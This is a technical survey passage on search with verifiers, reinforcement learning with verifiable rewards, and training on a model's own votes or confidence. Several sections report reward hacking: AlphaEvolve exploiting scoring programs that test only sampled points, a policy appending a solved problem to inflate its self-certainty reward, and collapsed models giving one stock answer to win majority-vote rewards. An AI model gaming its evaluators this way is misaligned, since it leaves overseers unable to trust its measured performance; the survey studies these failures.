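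### Search in games and programs

Board games let researchers measure a policy with and without search. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who won. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it gave the highest probability, and 5,185 when it used search. The difference of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

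The search improved play so much because it could distinguish good positions from bad ones. It explored possible continuations and scored the positions it reached with the network's own estimate of the eventual winner. That estimate serves as a critic, but AlphaGo Zero keeps using it after training, for every move. The rules give an exact result only at the end of a game, so choosing moves during play depends on an evaluator trained on those results.

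Chess provides an apparent counterexample. Ruoss and colleagues, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), trained a transformer with 270 million parameters that reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess without looking ahead. However, its training labels came from Stockfish, a chess engine that does search. Stockfish had estimated the value of every legal move in positions from 10 million games, and the network learned to predict those values and play the highest-valued move. The search took place before training, and the finished system still compares moves by a learned score. (Some networks may also have learned to plan internally, which is a question about their activations.)

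AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for computer programs. A language model proposes changes to existing programs, a scoring program runs the changed versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. Even many bad proposals do little harm as long as the scoring program rejects them.

That makes the scoring program the main weakness. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited loosely written scoring programs, for example ones that tested a condition only at selected points. If a function must be positive between 0 and 1 and the program checks a thousand values, the search may find a function that dips below zero between two of those values. Interval arithmetic would prevent this because it bounds a function over a whole range.

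This kind of exploitation requires no training. Reddy M and Karmakar found that an adversarial prompt did not make a language model write programs that fooled a judge, but selecting the ordinary samples that the judge rated highest produced large overestimates of quality. If one attempt in ten thousand produces a wrong output that the verifier accepts, a single answer is unlikely to be affected, but a search over a million candidates will find about a hundred such outputs.

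### Whether RLVR adds abilities or concentrates them

RLVR makes a model's first attempt more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems that the original model could not. Coverage is also the main evidence in this dispute.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved with 256 attempts fell.

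They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this check used only two problems. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, raised coverage at every k.

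On this account, RLVR does part of the selection in advance. A larger share of the trained policy's samples are answers that the verifier would have accepted, so the user needs fewer samples. But RLVR leaves much of the base model's coverage unused. With all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the model's internals. It finds that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors.

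The base models' success at large k may include lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires correct reasoning as well as a correct final answer, and argues that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. Luck therefore explains little of the GSM8K result, but the AIME check covered too few problems to support a firm conclusion.

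Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. Further training on the problem can't increase the number of problems the model solves in 256 attempts, but it can reduce the variety of its solutions to other problems. In their experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

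Early in training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that the fall in coverage is avoidable. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because the base model may already have had a small chance of solving some of the "unsolvable" problems. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

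Others question whether the curves cross at all. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested nine public models for statistical evidence of both an early gain and a later loss. At the usual limits on answer length, only one model met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for multiple tests. The limits also distort the comparison, because base models tend to write longer answers, which are cut off more often. At 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% for a version trained with RLVR.

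On 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between about 11 and 63 samples. There was no good evidence that two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind within 128 samples. Yang also trained a small model in four ways with GRPO. All four versions fell behind at around 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096, the largest number tested, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. The crossover therefore occurs in some models, but it is less general than the first results suggested.

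The effects on individual problems also varied widely around the averages. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RLVR, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training helped with hard problems, and the late loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the model came to repeat one wrong answer. Even when Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, it failed on most of these problems.

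These findings are consistent with both views. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues from theory that a crossover occurs if and only if training reduces success on enough of the hard problems that the base model occasionally solves. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. If training raises a success rate from 0.1% to 20%, the model has become more reliable at something it could already do, but the ability is new to a user who asks only once or twice.

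The losses matter most to anyone who plans to search. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a verifier help most on borderline problems, and RLVR can remove a model's ability to solve these even while pass@1 improves. Developers who will return the first answer should compare models by pass@1, but those who will run a reliable verifier over hundreds of samples should compare models with that verifier and that number of samples, and may find that the base model or an earlier checkpoint is better.

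## Training on a model's own votes and confidence

A trainer with no answer key, test suite or judge can reward an answer because many of the model's samples agree on it, or because the model generated it with high confidence. This is the closest that current practice comes to selection without an outside evaluator. Both rewards can raise accuracy almost as much as rewards based on known correct answers, at least for a while, although neither adds new information about which answers are correct.

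### Majority-vote reward

A *majority-vote reward* treats the policy's commonest answer as if it were the answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use the following procedure:

1. Take a batch of problems and sample many answers to each from the current policy.
2. For each problem, use the commonest final answer as the label, even if fewer than half of the samples agree on it.
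3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the policy once, then repeat with new samples.

In the 17 × 24 example, 408 and 398 tie with two votes each. If the program breaks the tie by choosing 408, it gives the same rewards as it would with the correct answer key. If it chooses 398, it gives the same rewards as it would with the misprinted key.

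A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the most common one appears twice. Majority voting wrongly gives those two a reward of 1 but correctly gives the other six a reward of 0. Gupta and Joshi report an example from the study that introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model by majority vote on the same questions it has to answer. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Assuming every problem had the same number of samples, about 87% of the rewards were correct on problems with wrong labels.

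However, the share of correct rewards overstates how well the method works. With *gold labels* (trusted correct answers), eight wrong answers would all earn 0, and the policy would learn nothing from them. Under voting, the two matching answers each get an advantage of +1.73, which reinforces a mistake.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore recommends rewarding the most common answer only if it has a large enough share of the votes and a clear lead over the runner-up. This rule would reject the tie between 408 and 398, but it would still reward a wrong answer that the policy gave in nearly all of its samples.

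### Self-certainty reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead of agreement. Their method, Intuitor, uses *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's predictions of each next token are from treating all tokens as equally likely. For an output of n tokens and a vocabulary V,

self-certainty = −(1/(n|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V| × pᵢ(j))

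where pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model gives to vocabulary item j at position i. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If the model gives each a probability of 0.25, its self-certainty is 0. If it gives one token 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is 0.43, and with 0.97 and 0.01 it is 2.08. Intuitor puts these scores into GRPO's formula for the advantage in place of the verifier's rewards. A confident 398 can therefore earn a higher reward than a hesitant 408.

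Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared four versions of the model. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was not part of the training.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Gold labels | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

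In mathematics, training on majority votes almost matched training on gold labels, and training on self-certainty came close. With self-certainty, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. Much of the increase probably came from learning to write readable answers, which requires little information about correctness.

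The policy could also exploit the confidence score. When a frozen copy of the original model calculated self-certainty, by about step 100 the policy had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. When the current policy calculated the score, training stayed stable for all 150 steps, but Gupta and Joshi cite longer runs with this setup that also collapsed.

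### The sharpening account

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both methods as *sharpening*, which makes the model's existing preferences stronger. On a single prompt, a vote can only return the answer that the policy already gives most often. Let p be the probability of that answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the policy at the start of each round. The best possible policy for the round gives the answer a probability of

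p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 25% would rise to 48%, 71% and 87% in three rounds. Real updates are smaller, but He and colleagues prove that if every update raises the probability and the most common answer never changes, the probability still approaches 1, so the policy eventually gives only that answer, whether it is 408 or 398.

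Drawing more samples makes the majority vote more likely to match the policy's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. *Label-free steering* (2026) shows that when the most common answer is correct, the chance of the vote missing it is at most (K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2). Here G is the number of samples, K is the number of possible answers, and Δ is the difference in probability between the correct answer and the runner-up. If there are two possible answers and the policy gives the correct one 65% of the time, Δ is 0.30 and 64 samples keep the chance of a wrong label below 6%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the counterpart for questions where the most common answer is wrong. If the policy gives the correct answer only 35% of the time in the same example, a vote over 64 samples has less than a 6% chance of choosing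 it.

Voting is therefore least reliable on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the majority answer is wrong much more often as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi report that it was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

He et al. also trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty over the whole solution. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model had started with, right or wrong. In the other three, its most likely answer switched between right and wrong.

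Sharpening on each prompt separately can't explain all of the improvement, though. If training did only this, a single answer could at best become as accurate as the original model's majority vote. But in the TTRL study, single answers after training were, on average, more accurate than the original model's majority vote among 64 samples. The accuracy of the vote itself also rose, from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500. Some information must therefore have passed from one problem to another.

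### Why wrong votes can give the right update

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. Each training step adds up the updates from many prompts and applies the total to one set of parameters, so the answers to any one prompt change mostly because of the other prompts. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own update caused less than 1% of the change in its output.

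A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. In the first batch used to train Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the prompts where the comparison was possible. The update from all the votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, according to a first-order estimate.

The effect of errors on training depends on whether errors from different prompts push the parameters in the same direction. Errors are *coherent* if they do and *incoherent* if their directions are unrelated. The sum of 100 errors of equal size is only about 10 times as large as one error if they are incoherent, but 100 times as large if they all point in the same direction. Updates from gold labels share a direction because much of what improves one solution improves others. In a large batch, they can therefore outweigh many incoherent errors.

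To make this precise, Wilson and colleagues divide the update from majority votes into two parts:

G_vote = a × G_gold + M

Here G_gold is the update that gold labels would have produced from the same samples. The number a only changes the size of the step, while M is perpendicular to G_gold and changes its direction. *Misdirection*, R, is the length of M divided by the length of G_gold. If a fraction ε of the B prompts in a batch have wrong labels, then

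R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)κ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)κ_g]

s_e is the typical size of an error, and s_g is the typical size of a gold update from one prompt. The coherence of the errors, κ_e, is the average alignment between errors on different prompts, and κ_g is the same quantity for gold updates. The following values assume that half the labels are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and κ_g is 0.02.

| Prompts in the batch | R if κ_e = 0 | R if κ_e = 0.02 |
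|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Even with half the labels wrong, misdirection shrinks toward zero as the batch grows if the errors are incoherent. Coherent errors keep it at or above ε(s_e/s_g)√(κ_e/κ_g), which is 0.50 here, however large the batch is.

### Measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues tested the theory by recording how each sampled response would change the model's parameters. This let them calculate the update that any reward would produce from the same responses. They compared the updates' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

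Even two updates from gold labels differ if they come from different prompts. The researchers therefore divided the prompts into halves and calculated

corrected cosine = X / √(YZ)

where X compares votes on one half with gold labels on the other, Y compares gold labels on both halves, and Z compares votes on both halves. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base the figures were 0.834, 0.842 and 0.831, giving 0.997. The correction estimates how closely the average updates would agree without the noise from choosing particular prompts. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

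| Model | Gold compared with gold | Votes compared with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

All five confidence intervals include 1, but those for the Llama models extend down to 0.92 and 0.94, so a modest difference in direction is still possible. The comparison also leaves out prompts on which every sample earns the same gold reward, including those where all eight answers are wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 prompts. Including them hardly changed the corrected cosine (0.985) but raised misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

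In the clearest test, Wilson and colleagues changed the pattern of reward errors but not their number. They reversed some of the gold rewards at random on one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then reversed the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones, which favours short answers on every prompt.

| Rewards reversed | Corrected cosine, random | Corrected cosine, shared rule |
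|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| About 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| About 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 20% reversed at random, the average update still pointed in the right direction, as the J scaling for random errors predicts. When the errors followed the shared rule, the update lost most of its agreement with the gold direction, and at 30% it pointed slightly away. Majority voting behaved like the random case because its mistakes were mostly specific to individual problems. This may also help explain why plausible wrong answers in the key did less harm in Zhu and Kang's experiments than a question-by-question calculation of J would suggest.

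A confidence reward has more coherent errors because it scores confident responses higher on every prompt. Intuitor's corrected cosine was 0.902 on the same model, or 0.969 after adjusting for response length. The length-adjusted value was only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models.

### Where gold labels stay ahead

Training on votes can produce a worse model than training on gold labels, even when each update is almost correct. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of prompts, once with votes and once with gold labels. They then measured the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 samples for each MATH-500 problem. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised this accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on gold labels had raised it to 84.5%.

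The difference was much smaller for single answers, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with gold labels. Training on votes thus mainly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt, as the sharpening account predicts. But it also corrected some majority answers. Of 66 difficult problems that the model had not trained on and whose original majority answer was wrong, 13 (20%) had a correct majority after training, compared with about 7% from resampling alone.

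Doubling the batch to 512 prompts did not close the gap between majority-vote and gold labels. After 10 steps, accuracy on the hardest problems was 54.5% with majority-vote labels and 58.2% with gold labels, although the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Labels also had to come from the current policy. The original model's votes were correct on 33% of prompts and the current policy's on 35%, but the original model's votes produced only 63% of the update from gold labels, compared with 98% for the current policy's votes.

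One likely reason for the gap is that errors accumulate from step to step. The sum of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the number of steps, but errors that share a direction add up in proportion to the number of steps. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards. The shared part is small, but if the cosine stayed at 0.030 and the errors kept a similar size, it would outweigh the unrelated part after about 34 steps. The training runs lasted only 26 steps, so they could not show what happens over hundreds.

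### Collapse in longer runs

Longer experiments show that training on votes often fails. In a study by He and colleagues, which used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 competition problems, votes at first worked as well as gold labels or better. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

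He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples for five rewards based on the model's own outputs. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. When the model collapsed, rewarding the probability of the output tended to produce very short answers, while rewarding low entropy (little uncertainty about the next token) often produced repetition.

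Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a large set of competition problems, its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. This behaviour gets the highest possible reward, because if a policy answers 408 to every question, all its samples agree and each gets a reward of 1. The advantages are then zero, so nothing in the reward pushes the policy back towards solving problems.

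These results are compatible with the gradient measurements. Early in training, the policy's mistakes differ from problem to problem and largely cancel. But the vote rewards the habit of giving one stock answer on every problem. Once that habit is common enough for training to reinforce it, the errors are coherent, and a larger batch can't cancel them. This account is an inference from separate experiments, since nobody has yet measured the coherence of errors throughout a run that collapses.

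Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model sees the same prompts repeatedly, and recommend fresh and varied ones. But He and colleagues found that repeated training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. This may be because, with a small set, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, so every advantage is zero and the parameters stop changing. A large set would still include problems on which the samples disagree. He and colleagues suggest that small sets cause only local changes, and they measured about twice as much drift from the original model with 512 problems as with 32.

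This stability makes voting more suitable for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for general training. In an experiment by He and colleagues, training on the 40 questions of the AMC 2023 mathematics competition improved accuracy on both AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 without a collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that using TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the AIME 2024 questions, without their answers, raised its accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%.

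Average accuracy can also hide losses. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training on votes made three models lose 21.6% of problems and gain only 0.7%, although pass@1 stayed level or rose. A trainer therefore needs at least a small set of problems with gold labels. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using such a set to decide when to stop training. This keeps the peak accuracy but does not prolong the improvement.

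### How much outside checking is enough

Outside checks can be much more valuable when they cover the votes most likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe three systems that combine voting with such checks:

- JURY-RL takes a vote and asks Lean to check a proof of the winning answer, so the proof checker has to consider only one answer for each problem. Averaged over nine benchmarks, one model scored 35.40, compared with 35.56 after training on gold labels.
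- In a study of active labelling, gold labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately. The same number of labels on randomly chosen problems did not.
- The system in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives answers that pass a tool's check more weight in the vote. Only 25% to 39% of the answers accepted by the tool were correct, but weighting the votes still beat ordinary voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse.

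The last result makes sense because a weak check only needs to change close votes in the right direction. Suppose a calculator accepts one of the two samples ending in 408 and neither of those ending in 398. If an accepted answer counts double, 408 wins by three votes to two. A filter that discards rejected answers would leave only one vote, and if the check rejected both samples ending in 408, the filter would remove every correct answer.

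*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own labels with external ones on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged its own solutions, and training then favoured those it accepted over those it rejected. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training and 44.1% after three rounds. Ordering the puzzles from easy to hard gave 44.8%, while using correct labels gave 53.3%.

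Self-training prepared the model to learn more from a later round of correct labels. One round with correct labels brought the untrained model to only 46.6%, but brought the model to 53.2% after one round of self-training. When the larger Gemma 12B could criticise and revise its own solutions, it reached 52.8% without outside help, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct labels. This result depends on how well the model can judge these puzzles, which is again the generation-verification gap.

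### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

One experiment seems to show that selection can work without any information about correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were based on gold labels.

A reward that does not depend on the answer has J = 0, so the basic policy gradient should have no direction on average. Consistent with this, Wilson and colleagues found that the update from random rewards stayed unrelated to the gold update at every batch size, though they measured updates at a point where GRPO's clipping rule has no effect. The improvement must therefore come from another part of the training procedure, from chance, or from something unusual about the model and the benchmark.

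Rulin Shao and colleagues attribute Qwen's improvement under random rewards to the clipping rule. If clipping limits increases to 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen what the model already does most often, even when the rewards are random. In Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which was associated with correct answers.

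Mingqi Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to *contamination*, meaning that the benchmark's problems were already in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with only 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable improvement. Training with random rewards may have helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

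Peter Chen and colleagues consider the model's strength more important. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal. They also report improvements in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen's data cannot explain.

The evidence for contamination is strong on MATH-500, and contamination is consistent with the loss of most of the improvement on AIME 2025, a newer competition. This evidence doesn't rule out the other explanations, which could apply in other cases. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The effect is also unreliable. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse in Rulin Shao and colleagues' experiments, and random rewards caused a collapse in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

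On all three accounts, the correct answers come from knowledge or abilities the model acquired before this training, so random rewards are not a true counterexample to the need for information about correctness. The dispute also casts doubt on other label-free results, because Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B throughout and the best-known TTRL results come from the same model. A trainer who sees an improvement from votes or confidence should repeat the run with random rewards and test both models on problems written after the base model's training data was collected. If random rewards help just as much, the votes or confidence probably contributed nothing.

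## Whether reliably true output implies an inner evaluator

Several mathematical results and a long debate in biology bear on whether a policy that gives true answers to problems no verifier has checked must contain something that separates true answers from false ones. Most of the arguments for such an inner evaluator show only that an evaluator is *recoverable*, meaning that an outsider can use the system's behaviour or internal state to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. An inner evaluator has to be *used*, meaning that the system's own output depends on that separation.

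### From generating answers to classifying them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that generates few errors can also be used to classify outputs as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid outputs, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the trained model is a distribution p̂. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

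To turn the model into a classifier, an outsider looks up the probability of an output and labels it valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test set for this classifier takes half its examples from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from the errors. If err_iiv is the share of the test set that the classifier labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then for any model

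err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If A is the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above the threshold, then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to A. When the model answers prompts, the second term becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, and the threshold also uses that smallest number.

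The proof works by bounding how much probability the model can give to valid outputs below the threshold. If the classifier rejects many valid outputs, the training distribution gives a lot of probability to outputs below the threshold, and so does a model with a small δ. Each valid output there has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold must fall on errors.

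For example, suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about and has no information about the other 20%. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%. The training text always gives a date. The table compares three ways of handling the 20% it doesn't know.

| Answer about unknown people | 2 × err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
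|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any date, all equally likely | 20% | 0 | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Always 1 January | 20% | 19.9% | None | 19.9% |
| Always "I don't know" | 20% | 20% | None | 0 |

In the first row, each guess has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects both right and wrong dates for unknown people, and the theorem correctly predicts that the model will make errors nearly 20% of the time. In the other two rows, the model puts all its probability on one answer that the training text rarely or never gives. This makes δ so large that the theorem no longer implies any errors, although the model that always says 1 January makes as many as the model in the first row.

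Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all outputs in A by some factor and renormalising would improve the model's predictions. So a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ. A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every plausible output the same probability also has a δ of zero.

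Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective from pretraining, so the argument for a small δ does not carry over. The inequality still holds for a model trained this way, but it may imply nothing. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4, in which the pretrained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning is less so. They also point out that a database of answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because they should not hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models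 can abstain.

One version of the theorem has no calibration term and therefore does constrain models after reinforcement learning. It applies when every question has exactly one valid answer among at least C choices and abstaining is not an option. At least one threshold then exists for which

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × err_iiv

If a policy answers four-choice questions with an error rate of 1%, some threshold on its probabilities classifies answers as correct or incorrect with an error rate of at most 0.67%. It follows that if no threshold classifies answers well, the policy must make errors. For example, a model that predicts each word from only the previous two sees the same words, "out of", whether it is completing "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of". It therefore cannot classify the completions "her mind" and "his mind" better than chance, and it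 must get at least half of them wrong.

This is the best mathematical support for the idea that reliable generation requires the ability to evaluate. It shows that an evaluator is recoverable, meaning that a person who knows the threshold can use the model's probabilities to tell valid outputs from invalid ones. But it doesn't show that the model uses this evaluator. In the first row of the birthday table, the threshold separates the known dates from the guesses almost perfectly, yet the model states the guesses anyway.

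The classifier's test also draws wrong answers at random, and these are easier to reject than the model's own mistakes. For the model that always outputs 1 January, the classifier accepts every date the model gives, so its J on the model's own outputs is zero. For 17 × 24, the classifier accepts both 408 and the wrong answer 398 if each has a probability of 25% and the other four answers have 12.5% each, because the threshold with five possible errors is 20%.

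### What log-probabilities reveal about value

Reinforcement learning suggests another argument, because in one idealised case the policy's probabilities encode the expected reward of each choice. Suppose training maximises expected reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. The temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. In a state s, the best policy maximises

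Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) − τ Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where Q(s,a), the *action value*, is the value of choosing a and then continuing optimally. As *Beyond Imitation* (2025) notes in its derivation, this problem has a single solution because the objective is strictly concave. Setting the derivative for each action to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, makes π(a|s) proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/τ). Taking logarithms gives

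log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

where V(s) = τ log Σ e^(Q(s,a)/τ) is the *state value*. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use the identity to explain why a capable model might carry information about its chances of success, and they present it explicitly as motivation rather than proof.

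Suppose the whole answer to 17 × 24 is one action, with a value of 1 for 408 and 0 for each of five wrong numbers. At τ = 0.5, the best policy gives 408 a probability of 59.6% and each wrong number 8.1%. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 2, and multiplying by τ gives 1, the difference in value. Anyone who knows τ can therefore calculate the difference in value between any two answers from their probabilities.

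One cannot tell from the probabilities how good the best answer is. If every answer to one question has a value of 0.9 and every answer to another has 0.1, the best policy is uniform in both cases, because V(s) absorbs whatever the values have in common. V(s) is also not the chance of success, because it includes the entropy bonus. In the example it is 1.26, more than the largest possible reward. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish this idealised state value from the quantity they want to find in a network, which is the probability that the current model will reach a correct answer from a given point.

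The identity also changes with the training objective. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when training penalises drift from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy, action value minus state value equals the strength of the penalty, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. In that paper, the reference is the policy that generated the samples. With β = 1, the correct answer key and the usual starting probabilities for 17 × 24, the best policy is as follows.

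| Answer | Value | Before | After | Log of new probability | Log of new/old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 25% | 47.5% | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| 398 | 0 | 25% | 17.5% | −1.74 | −0.36 |
| Each other number | 0 | 12.5% | 8.7% | −2.44 | −0.36 |

The ratio correctly gives all five wrong answers the same value. The new probability alone makes 398 look better than the other wrong answers, but only because 398 was a more common mistake before training. Someone with the trained model but not the reference policy cannot separate the effect of the reward from the model's earlier tendencies.

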